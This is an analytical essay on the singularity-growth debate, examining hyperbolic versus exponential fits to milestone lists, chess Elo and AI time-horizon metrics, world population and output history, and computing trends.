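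Korotayev found a better check on independence in the work of the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had listed revolutions in the history of life and civilisation at about the same time as Modis, without knowing of his work. They shared no sources, and only one event has more or less the same name and date on both lists. Yet the two lists accelerate in almost the same way, so arbitrary choices are unlikely to have produced the pattern. But both men were looking back from about 2000, so they could still have had the same bias of memory. Comparing lists written in different centuries, each counted back from its own date, would test this more directly.

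### Panov's and Korotayev's dates for the singularity

If the pace of events follows a hyperbola, one can estimate the date on which the events converge instead of assuming that date is the present. In *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, Panov (2005) fitted nineteen events to the formula tₙ = t* − T/αⁿ, where tₙ is the date of the nth event, T is the length of the whole period, α is the ratio of each phase's length to the next, and t* is the date on which the series converges. The best fit gave a t* of 2004, give or take 15 years, and an α of 2.67, which means the wait for each event is about 0.63 of the time remaining until t*.

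Panov conceded that there is no exact method for selecting the events, and warned against using his formula for serious prediction into the far future. He did extrapolate it backwards, and estimated that the chemistry leading to life took about six billion years. Because this would have begun long before the Earth existed, he suggested that life had come from other planets. Another possible conclusion is that the formula doesn't apply before the first event.

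Korotayev instead divided one year by each wait to get a rate, and fitted the rates to C/(t* − t)^β. He chose the date t* that gave the best fit by least squares, which minimises the squared errors. This gave a t* of 2029 and a β of 1.003 for Modis's milestones, and a t* of 2027 and a β of 1.01 for Panov's list. A β of exactly 1 gives the simple hyperbola, and Korotayev stressed how close both values of β were to 1.

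Both fits have an R² of about 0.999, meaning that the curve accounts for about 99.9 percent of the variation in the data. A high R² is easy to reach when the data are spread this widely. If points spread evenly over nine powers of ten missed a line by a typical factor of 1.5, R² would still be about 0.995 on logarithmic scales. A high R² also does not make the date precise. Moving t* by 30 years changes the time remaining by less than 1 percent for every event more than 3,000 years old, so the estimate depends almost entirely on a handful of recent events. Panov's own fit and Korotayev's fit to Panov's list give dates 23 years apart.

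The latest date in Panov's range, 2019, has passed. Korotayev's two dates are still ahead, but his formula for Modis's milestones implies that more milestones should come before 2029. Starting from the last one on the list, the internet, dated to 1995, the formula puts the next three in about 2012, 2020 and 2024. Korotayev reads 2029 as a probable turning point, after which the pace of change will slow, rather than as the date of an explosion.

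### The milestones that did not arrive

In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, dated 2024 but written a few years earlier, Modis made a similar comparison using events. He assumed that all his milestones were equally important, and that the complexity each one added was inversely proportional to the wait until the next. An exponential and a bell-shaped curve fitted the past values about equally well, except that the exponential overestimated the most recent one. The exponential predicted milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the bell curve predicted the next one in about 2033 and another in 2078. Modis judged that none of the five milestones the exponential predicted had occurred, and concluded that complexity was at its peak and would soon decline.

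Modis's "exponential" is exponential in the milestone number, not in time. The complexity added rises by a factor of about 2.1 at each milestone, and the wait for the next one shrinks by the same factor. The waits therefore add up to a finite total, and the series converges in about 2022. This is a hyperbola in calendar time, like the line on the Countdown chart. The missing milestones are therefore evidence against a hyperbola that converges in the early 2020s, which is roughly the line that Drum extended. They do not show that progress in any particular technology has stopped being exponential.

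Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, adds the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable in importance to the internet. His exponential had predicted the next milestone fourteen years earlier than that, and his bell curve ten years later, so neither forecast did well. His new fit covers only the human period, from the domestication of fire onwards, and puts the next comparable milestone in about 2050 to 2052.

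For the new list, Modis gathered 128 events, including 25 that ChatGPT suggested and he checked and edited. The new list dates the domestication of fire to 700,000 years ago, compared with about 325,000 on the older list, but a change of that size barely moves a point on logarithmic axes. The choice of recent events has a much larger effect. Modis lists nothing between the internet in 1995 and AI in 2023, a gap of 28 years. Including the smartphone of 2007 would make the gap after the internet 12 years, close to the 14 that his exponential had predicted.

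## How the choice of measure changes the curve

The shape of a chart of machine intelligence depends on how its maker scores the machines, just as the shape of a milestone chart depends on which events its maker includes. Suppose the best system scores 2, 4, 8 and 16 in four successive years. The score doubles every year, so growth is exponential. Two other scales would rank these systems in the same order but change the curve. The base-2 logarithm of the score gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is linear growth. Raising 2 to the power of the score gives 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, which bends upward even on a logarithmic chart.

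If a measure I grows exponentially, as e^(kt), then log I grows linearly, as kt, and exp I grows doubly exponentially, as e^(e^(kt)). Taking the logarithm or exponential of a measure therefore changes its type of growth. Some other changes of scale affect only the rate. If the side of a square grows exponentially, its area also grows exponentially, at twice the rate, and both are straight lines on a logarithmic chart.

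Many quantities, such as a town's population, can be measured by counting. Intelligence is different, because two machines with an intelligence of 10 don't add up to one with an intelligence of 20. Ord points out that researchers disagree about what intelligence is. The AI researcher François Chollet, for example, equates it with how efficiently a system learns new abilities, not with the abilities themselves. Ord adds that even if everyone agreed on a ranking of all AI systems, they would still need a rule for turning the ranking into numbers.

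Ranking systems by capability hardly constrains the shape of the progress curve. If one scored each record-breaking system as 2 to the power of the year it appeared, progress would be exactly exponential whatever the systems could do. Nobody would accept that scale, but the ranking alone gives no reason to reject it.

### The chess record

In his second post for Princeton CITP, Felten showed a chart of computer chess ratings, which rose in nearly a straight line from the 1980s to 2018. Algorithms had been improving about as fast as computing power, and he concluded that exponential improvements in the inputs had produced "merely linear" improvement in the output.

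The ratings use the Elo system, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated d points higher should score a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points. A lead of 100 gives 64 percent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 percent, or odds of ten to one. The system rests on a simpler model, which assigns each player a strength and makes the odds between two players equal to the ratio of their strengths. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes this model as a lottery in which each player holds as many tickets as their strength and one ticket drawn at random decides the game. An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength (Neumann and Gros, 2022, *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*), so a straight line in Elo is an exponential in strength.

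*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives a longer record, covering chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The table converts both records into playing strength. For Felten's record, it uses the rate of about 50 points a year that he gave in a later post.

| Record | Elo points gained per year | Growth in strength per year | Doubling time of strength | Growth in computing power per year |
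|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felten, 1980s to 2018 | 50 | 33% | 2.4 years | 60% |
| Thompson and colleagues, 1957 to 2019 | 37.6 | 24% | 3.2 years | 38% |

Chess programs improved linearly in Elo points and exponentially in playing strength, and both descriptions are correct. Felten was still right that output lagged behind input, because computing grew at a faster exponential rate than strength. In the longer record, ten times as much computing went with a gain of 242 Elo points, which makes a program only about four times as strong.

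The choice of scale can also hide a pattern. Neumann and Gros trained neural networks of different sizes to play the board games Connect Four and Pentago using AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself. In both games, playing strength rose as about the 0.55 power of the computing used in training. Such power laws are common in machine learning, but Neumann and Gros write that games researchers sometimes overlooked them because they reported Elo ratings, which turn a power law into a logarithmic curve.

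Several readers told Felten that linear progress in Elo was really exponential progress in quality. He replied in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), where he defined "ExpElo" as the exponential of the Elo rating and agreed that it predicts results exactly as well as Elo does. He wrote that anyone can turn a linear measure into an exponential one this way, so the question is which measure best captures what people mean by intelligence at a given task. He chose Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide.

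This is good evidence that Elo is a convenient way to classify people. But a 200-point gap always multiplies the odds by about 3.2, so classes that are evenly spaced in rating are also separated by equal ratios of strength. We therefore can't tell from the convention whether skill is the rating or the strength. Ord also uses chess as an example and thinks it is unclear whether "linear" or "exponential" describes the progress better.

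One reader objected more generally that we only have an ordering of players, so any numerical scale is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was "arguably correct for chess", but said that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. The choice of scale remains largely open with error rates too. If a system's error rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent and then to 0.1 percent, its accuracy rises by 9 percentage points and then by only 0.9, while the average number of images it classifies per error rises tenfold each time.

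A ceiling is harder to remove by changing the scale. Felten noted that a chess program can't play better than perfectly. A player who makes one mistake every two games would score at least 25 percent against a perfect opponent, and so must be within about 200 points of the highest possible rating. He cited research by Ken Regan that put this maximum at around 3600. Stockfish, then the leading program, was rated about 3400, and Felten expected progress to level off within a few years. By July 2021 the best program had reached 3547, according to Thompson and colleagues. If the two ratings are comparable, the gain was about 42 points a year, so the levelling had barely begun. But in Connect Four, where a solver can play perfectly, Neumann and Gros found that ratings followed the logarithmic trend until the programs came within about ten points of the solver, and then stopped rising.

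### Inputs and outputs

The two sides disagree partly because they plot different things. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil counted network nodes and calculations per second. Both are inputs, the resources that people use to build and run systems. Felten plotted an output, how well the systems perform. Computing power can grow exponentially while Elo rises linearly, so Kurzweil's charts don't contradict Felten's.

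Inputs have natural units, such as operations or dollars, so one can test whether they grow exponentially without first defining intelligence. But Good's argument and Thorstad's definition of the singularity hypothesis are about outputs. Inferring exponential growth in intelligence from exponential growth in computing requires a further premise about how much each increase in computing raises ability.

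Thompson and colleagues estimated how performance depends on computing power in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power explained between 49 and 94 percent of the improvement in these fields. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 246 more Elo points in Go, a third of a degree less error in three-day weather forecasts, and 6.7 more points on a 100-point scale for predicted protein structures. At the oil company BP, it was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in the share of wells that struck oil, after adjusting for the growing difficulty of finding oil. In these cases linear gains seemed to require exponential increases in computing power, whereas economists usually assume that output grows as a power of the input.

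The chess and Go results differ from the usual assumption because their units are logarithmic. Measured in strength itself, both are power laws. The weather result is better evidence of diminishing returns, since degrees are not a logarithm of a more basic measure of forecasting skill. Even so, a linear trend can't describe these outputs for long. Forecast error can't fall below zero, and at 43 percentage points for each tenfold increase, BP's success rate would go from 0 to 100 percent in fewer than three such increases.

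Felten used the chess record to question Good's argument. He suggested that if designing machines is like playing chess, the rate at which intelligence grows might be proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence at time T would then grow roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. The logarithm comes from using Elo. If the speed of design instead followed playing strength, which rises as about the 0.6 power of computing, intelligence would grow as about T^2.5. Over a period ten times as long, it would rise about 300-fold instead of somewhat more than tenfold. This is much faster than Felten estimated but still slower than exponential, so his doubt about an explosion still holds.

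The board game Hex gives a different answer. Neumann and Gros calculated from earlier results that playing strength in Hex rises as about the 1.3 power of computing. If the speed of design rose as the 1.3 power of intelligence, growth would be hyperbolic. But no board game can show which exponent applies to machine design. Good's process depends on how much faster a more intelligent designer improves the next machine, and measuring that requires evidence about AI research.

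### What a logarithm cannot remove

Ord compares a measure A with its logarithm, B. If A grows exponentially, B grows linearly, and if A grows doubly exponentially, B grows exponentially. Whether growth counts as faster than exponential therefore depends on which measure one plots. But some properties of a curve stay the same when the scale changes. If A becomes infinite at some date, B becomes infinite on the same date, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit.

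For example, the base-2 logarithm of the hyperbola 1/(1 − t/5) is the number of times the hyperbola has doubled since the start. This logarithm grows much more slowly than the hyperbola but still passes every finite level before year 5. Taking the logarithm again would not change the date of the singularity. By contrast, the doubly exponential series 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 becomes a straight line on ordinary axes after two logarithms.

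Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. Elo and playing strength are similar in this sense, so either can be used to look for a finite-time singularity. This result is less useful when only a historical record is available, because every recorded value is finite. Any claim that a curve is heading for infinity therefore assumes that an equation will keep holding beyond the data.

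### When infinity means 100 percent

Measures that aren't similar can differ even on whether there is a singularity. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which is how long a machine runs, on average, before something goes wrong. The table follows an imaginary system that makes one fewer error per 100 tasks each year.

| Year | Errors per 100 tasks | Reliability | Average number of tasks per error |
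|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 1 | 4 | 96% | 25 |
| 2 | 3 | 97% | 33 |
| 3 | 2 | 98% | 50 |
| 4 | 1 | 99% | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | infinite |

The last column is 20/(1 − t/5), a hyperbola with a singularity at year 5. On a logarithmic chart it would bend upward more and more steeply. Reliability rises in a straight line to 100 percent over the same years. Perfect reliability may be hard to achieve, but it is physically possible, and a system that has it can still be useless at every other kind of task.

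Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the way people describe a thing. Karl Schwarzschild's equations for a black hole, published in 1916, contained an infinity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that different coordinates would remove this infinity but not the one at the centre.

Time horizons behave much like the last column of the table. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled human would need. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time that the task requires. The 50 percent horizon is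 then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. On this model, the 80 percent horizon is about a third as long. At high success rates, each additional "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, divides the horizon by about ten.

A simple model shows how the horizon depends on step accuracy. If every step of a task must succeed and each fails independently with probability ε, the chance of completing n steps is (1 − ε)^n. This falls to one half at the horizon, when n is about 0.69/ε. An error rate of 1 percent per step gives a horizon of 69 steps, and 0.1 percent gives 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates that doubling the horizon every period requires step accuracy to rise from 50 percent to 71, 84, 92 and 96 percent, in shrinking increments. The same progress can therefore appear as flattening accuracy or as an exponentially growing horizon.

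The assumption of a constant failure rate may be too simple. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord has since concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. The paper argues that horizon data can't establish this, because differences in difficulty between tasks would produce the same pattern. The curves fitted in the later analyses would put the 80 percent horizon at 15 to 28 percent of the 50 percent horizon, instead of the roughly 32 percent implied by a constant failure rate. This changes the conversion between success rates and horizons, but a horizon can still go to infinity while success only approaches 100 percent.

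A system with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of task in METR's test with perfect reliability, however long they were. Ord writes that such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and that another system might solve much harder problems with less computing. A longer horizon also would not by itself shorten the time it takes to build the next system. Similarly, he writes that even unlimited computing might not help a system at tasks whose answers nobody can reliably check, because much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can verify.

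### Defending a measure

Critics can't refute the idea of an intelligence explosion with a straight line on a logarithmic chart unless they can defend the measure on the vertical axis. A steady exponential in time horizons might accompany accelerating progress in AI research, if each doubling of the horizon let AI take over a larger share of the work. Defenders of the idea also need to justify their measure when a line bends upward. The bend might come from AI speeding up its own development, or only from errors on one set of tasks nearing zero.

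The measure should depend on the effect that people care about. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use the same AI system. One checks its code every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible between checks, so the benefit of further progress is limited because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task and could keep benefiting from progress with no obvious limit. The researchers conclude that choosing a metric requires a substantive judgment about which abilities matter. They also recommend tracking the revenue that AI systems earn, which is measured in a unit people already value. However, revenue would be a poor guide to self-improvement if a company kept its best research system for its own use.

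The date when a program passes a fixed human level is the same on any scale that preserves the ranking, and so is the time between any two levels of ability. At 50 Elo points a year, a program would take about 18 years to climb from 2000, the rating of a strong club player, to 2882, the highest rating any person had reached by 2021. Plotting strength instead of Elo would change how far the curve rises, but the climb would still take about 18 years.

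The same approach also works for comparing speeds of research. If AI brought ten years' worth of human-only progress in one year, as in Altman's example, systems would pass the same levels of ability ten times as fast, whatever scale is used to measure ability. Measuring that speed-up would require estimating how long people would have taken to reach those levels without AI.

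## Doubling times in population, output and computing

The records of population, economic output and computing power are long enough to test the claim that progress has been exponential. A percentage growth rate is not enough to show exponential growth, because a hyperbola also has one at each moment, and it keeps rising. Felten, however, argued in his first post for Princeton CITP that if people naturally quote a quantity's growth as a percentage or a doubling time, as they do for national output, the quantity is growing exponentially.

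Arguing against Felten, Christiano cited population growth rates of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent a year, which correspond to doubling times of about 69,000, 6,900, 690 and 70 years. Christiano agreed that output had grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but said that almost every measure of human output had grown faster than exponentially over longer periods. He and Felten therefore disagreed partly about how far back to look.

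### The population equation of 1960

Researchers had noticed the longer pattern well before the debate about AI. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an equation in *Science* that fitted two thousand years of population estimates and gave an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. David Roodman (2020) explains their reasoning in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. If two towns each grow at 1 percent a year, their combined population also grows at 1 percent, so in exponential growth a population's size doesn't affect its growth rate. But people compete for land and food, which slows growth as numbers rise, and they copy one another's inventions, which speeds it up.

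The equation allows for either effect by making the growth rate equal to s × y^B, where y is the population and s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the population doubles. For any B above zero, the population reaches infinity at a finite date, and its growth rate is 1/(B × T), where T is the number of years left until that date. The three researchers found a B of about 1, which gives a growth rate of 1 percent a year with 100 years left and 2 percent with 50 years left. Models of AI that improves AI use an equation of the same form, with capability in place of population.

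When B is 1, the population doubles each time the time left before the final date halves. There were about 3 billion people in 1960, so the equation predicted 6 billion in about 1993 and 12 billion in about 2010. The population reached 6 billion in 1999, six years late, but was only 7 billion in 2010. For early October 2026, five weeks before the final date, the equation gives roughly two trillion people, compared with an actual population of a little over 8 billion.

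### More people, more ideas, more people

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). A larger population has more ideas, and everyone can use an idea such as a better plough at the same time, so technology improves faster. Better technology produces more food. In a society near subsistence, the extra food lets the population grow until income per person returns to its original level, and the larger population then has even more ideas.

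Kremer assembled population estimates going back a million years and tested whether the population at each date predicted its growth rate until the next. Using data up to 1960, he estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. On that estimate, each doubling of the population more than doubled its growth rate. According to Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), a blog post about von Foerster's equation, the world's population barely increased between 2000 BC and 1000 BC but doubled between 1910 and 1960.

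### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, studied gross world product, the total output of the world economy. For ancient times, he multiplied population estimates by estimates of income per person, which he set at a subsistence level of $400 a year for 10,000 BC and earlier. His model uses the same equation but adds a small constant rate of decay and random shocks. The shocks carry forward, so an epidemic that delays an invention also slows the growth that would have followed. Kremer instead gave each interval a separate error.

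Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, based on data from 10,000 BC to 2019. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent, so the next doubling takes about a third less time. Exponential growth would require a B of zero, eleven standard errors below the estimate. When he ran the model forward from 2019, output reached infinity by 2047 in half of the simulations.

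The estimate of B lay between 0.43 and 0.63 in four versions of the data. Roodman also raised and lowered the older figures by their estimated uncertainty, which moved the median date only to 2043 or 2050. But this test shifts all the old figures in the same direction, so it doesn't show what would happen if some were too high and others too low.

Roodman concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could either grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. He does not expect output to become infinite in 2047. His model also fits recent decades badly. Since 1960, each observation has fallen lower in the range the model predicted for it. Without random shocks, a curve with a B of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 would have been growing at about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. World output grew by an average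 of 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling over that period.

### Hanson's sequence of exponentials

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson divided much the same history into a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before. He fitted two models to world output over two million years, one that adds four exponentials together and another that combines three and lets the transitions between them be sudden or gradual.

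| Era | Doubling time with four exponentials | Doubling time with three exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from about 1730 | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Hanson suggests that a new way of producing things starts small and grows quickly inside an older, slower-growing economy. Total output keeps growing at roughly its old rate until the new sector makes up a large share of it. Farming populations, for example, seem to have grown exponentially for several thousand years before farming became the main source of output.

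Felten's claim still fails on this reading. Each era is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but the farming line is about 250 times as steep as the hunting line, so the record as a whole bends sharply upward. Hanson thought it might bend again, and Econlib (2008) quotes his estimate that another transition like the last two would cut the world economy's doubling time to between a week and a month.

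Hanson preferred the version with three exponentials because he found the 58-year term hard to interpret. In that version, the world economy is still midway between farming and industry, so its doubling time should keep falling from about 15 years towards 6.3. Output took 19 years to double after 2000, so Hanson's preferred fit has so far overestimated growth, as Roodman's has.

### Guesswork in the early figures

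Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined the data behind the hyperbola and found very little support for it. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He found somewhat better evidence in archaeological records, and it weakly conflicted with a steadily rising growth rate. He has no doubt that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a single transition explains this at least as well as a hyperbola spanning ten thousand years. He also suspects that Kremer overstated innovation's role in the growth of farming societies.

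An error in one population figure can remove the acceleration. Kremer and Roodman relied on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of population history, which puts the world population at about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, the average doubling time fell from about 1,850 years before AD 1 to about 1,130 years between AD 1 and 1500. If the true population in AD 1 was 50 percent larger, the doubling time instead rose from about 1,670 years to 2,040. Roodman allows for an error of 75 percent in the AD 1 figure.

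There is even less evidence for the doubling time of Hanson's hunting era. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he assumed fairly steady growth and derived the doubling time from a population that rose from about 10,000 to 4 million over two million years. His 2000 paper had one estimate in between, half a million people at about 750,000 BC. That figure makes the growth look steady, with doubling times of about 220,000 years before that date and 250,000 after it. But Roodman noticed that the calculation behind it, in a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss, seems to contain a mistake. Multiplying Weiss's inhabited area by his population density gives nearly 10 million people, more than were alive when farming began. In older estimates by Edward Deevey, which Kremer and Roodman used, the doubling time falls from about 230,000 to 160,000 years. Roodman's preferred estimate leaves out everything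 before 10,000 BC.

Garfinkel mainly tested whether the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy (B = 1). Evidence against that doesn't rule out smaller values of B, and any value above zero still makes the line curve upward. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth. That seems fair for the whole period, but the evidence for acceleration within the farming era is much weaker.

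### Why a hyperbola resembles joined exponentials

Short pieces of a hyperbola are nearly straight on a logarithmic chart. If output follows a hyperbola with a B of 1, the best straight line is off by at most about 12 percent over any stretch of fourfold growth, and about 29 percent over any stretch of eightfold growth. Roodman allows for a 25 percent error in the population of 1700, so errors in the data could hide either gap.

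Exponential and hyperbolic growth would be easier to tell apart over a longer period. The population grew about a hundredfold between 10,000 BC and 1500, and over that range a single exponential would differ from a hyperbola by nearly a factor of three in the middle. Good estimates for the middle of the farming era could therefore show which curve fits better, but much of that era falls within the period for which Garfinkel traced the estimates to one paragraph.

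Goodness of fit doesn't settle the choice between these models either. Hanson reported an average error of 1.8 percent for his four exponentials and 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But the four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers, a starting level and a growth rate for each, while a hyperbola has only two or three. A commenter under Garfinkel's post raised the same objection to a model of three exponentials and added that the model fits the data after 1500 very badly.

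Sudden drops in the doubling time would be better evidence for a sequence of exponentials. On a hyperbola with a B of 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the doubling time can't fall by a factor of four in one step. The research group AI Impacts looked for such drops in estimates of world output and found that output doubled between 4000 BC and 3000 BC, though every earlier doubling had taken more than 4,000 years. This would favour Hanson if the estimates were reliable, but they cover the same poorly documented period.

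### The slowdown since the 1960s

The figures since 1950 are much more reliable and do not show continuing acceleration. Population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen to about 1 percent. Births per woman halved, from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Higher output no longer led to faster population growth, as Kremer's loop requires, because richer families chose to have fewer children.

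In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Tom Davidson (2021) argues that this change helps explain both the long acceleration of world output and the steady growth of output per person in leading economies over the last 150 years. As long as extra output led to more people, the number of potential inventors could grow faster than exponentially. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he adds that new ideas probably get harder to find. If so, even exponential growth needs an exponentially growing population, and it isn't surprising that growth hasn't risen since 1880. Machines that could do research would restore the link between output and the number of researchers, since people could use extra output to build more of them.

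In the United States, output per person has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, and Roodman finds its line on a logarithmic plot remarkably steady. The line for total output becomes less steep, because population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. If output per person grew at its average rate in both decades, the doubling time of total output rose from about 15 years to 29.

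Productivity growth varied more. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon found that American output per hour of work grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1890 to 1920, 2.8 percent from 1920 to 1970 and 1.6 percent from 1970 to 2014. The doubling time fell from 47 years to 25 and then rose to 43. Gordon attributes the fast middle period largely to inventions such as electric power and the internal combustion engine, whose main benefits could come only once. He argues that computers and the internet raised growth again, but only for about a decade.

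Thomas Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, questions whether productivity growth was ever exponential. He finds that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by a roughly fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. If the yearly gain is 2 percent of today's level, productivity doubles in 50 years. By then the growth rate has fallen to 1 percent, so the next doubling takes 100 years. On a logarithmic chart, productivity rises less and less steeply. For the distant past, Philippon finds that productivity follows straight lines on ordinary axes, with the yearly gain increasing around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report strong evidence for the same pattern across countries and periods, and find that professional forecasts also fit it better than an exponential.

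Christiano's forecast, by contrast, can soon be clearly tested. His post *Hyperbolic growth* lists a 20-year doubling of world output ending in 2025, a 10-year doubling ending in 2035 and a 5-year doubling ending in 2040. To double in ten years, output would have to grow by about 7 percent a year, nearly twice its average rate between 2000 and 2019.

### Moore's law and the many rates of computing

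In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a given area of chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. Felten used the common compromise of 18 months. All three rates are straight lines on a logarithmic chart, but over fifty years a two-year doubling time gives a 34-million-fold increase, 18 months about a ten-billion-fold increase, and one year about a million-billion-fold increase.

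Different parts of information technology also grew at different rates. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated how much information the world's machines could compute, transmit and store between 1986 and 2007. The table uses the per-person doubling times from The Economic Realms' *Future Studies can have great relevance to economics*.

| Capacity per person | Doubling time | Increase over 21 years |
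|---|---|---|
| Application-specific computing | 14 months | 260,000-fold |
| General-purpose computing | 18 months | 16,000-fold |
| Telecommunication | 34 months | 170-fold |
| Storage | 40 months | 79-fold |

Telecommunication and storage grew much more slowly than computing over this period, so a single doubling time for "information technology" would describe none of the four well. The doubling times are also averages over 21 years, so an average of 18 months could reflect a steady 18 months or a fall from 24 months to 12.

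Straight lines are nevertheless common in technology. According to Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply Beyond Transistors*, researchers who compared forecasting rules across many industries found that a rule of exponential improvement over time was nearly as accurate as Wright's law, at least over a few decades. Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage. The two rules make the same predictions when production grows exponentially, as it does for many products. If production speeds up, Wright's law implies that costs will fall faster too.

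### Did computing itself accelerate?

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil wrote that computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He called this a double exponential and attributed the "second level" of exponential growth to the extra money that cheaper computing attracts. But his three doubling times could equally describe three exponentials joined end to end.

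In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that computing performance had improved over manual calculation by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the measure, or 41 to 46 doublings. Unlike Kurzweil, who saw a smooth rise, he concluded that "there was a major break in the trend around World War II", when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones.

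Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested these possibilities against each other. They used six data series, which measure data storage, data transmission and computing speed, each in absolute terms and per dollar. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. The computing series run from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. The researchers kept only the points that set a new performance record. The engineers who compiled the data had judged all six trends to be roughly exponential, and Kelly had also argued for a constant slope.

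The researchers fitted the same family of curves as von Foerster's equation, which includes exponentials (B = 0) and hyperbolas (B > 0). In all six cases, B was statistically significantly above zero and doubling times shrank. They then compared three curves that could explain the shrinkage. In a hyperbola, the doubling time falls linearly to zero. In Kurzweil's double exponential, it falls by the same percentage each year and never reaches zero. In a pair of joined exponentials, it falls once and is otherwise constant.

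The plain exponential failed in every case, but the data could not distinguish between the joined exponentials, the hyperbola and the double exponential. The researchers scored each curve for closeness of fit, with a penalty for extra adjustable numbers. The joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six records, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four, but the differences were too small to be conclusive. The three curves lie close together over the recorded period and diverge widely afterwards. The estimated dates of the singularities were also too uncertain to be useful.

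Each record joins several technologies, so a line that bends upward over a century could consist of straight pieces, each steeper than the last, as in Hanson's account of the world economy. The data also stop in the early 2000s, so they can't show whether the acceleration continued.

Output did not keep pace with computing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds no sign that American economic growth accelerated as Kurzweil expected. Growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle".

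### Which lines are straight

The table gives the most likely shape of each line on a logarithmic scale.

| Series | Period | Shape | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 10,000 BC to the 1960s | Bends upward | Acceleration before 1500 |
| World population | Since the 1960s | Bends downward | Little |
| World output | 10,000 BC to about 1960 | Bends upward | Smooth curve or separate steps |
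| World output | Since about 1960 | Roughly straight | Possible slight downward bend |
| US output per person | Since 1820 | Straight | Causes of the steadiness |
| US output per hour | 1890 to 2014 | Steepens after 1920, flattens after 1970 | Whether the slowdown is permanent |
| Total factor productivity | Between Philippon's breaks | Bends downward | Disputed with standard growth theory |
| Computing and telecommunication capacity | 1986 to 2007 | Averages can't show | Changes within the period |
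| Storage, transmission and computing speed | Nineteenth century to early 2000s | Bends upward | Smooth curve or a single break |

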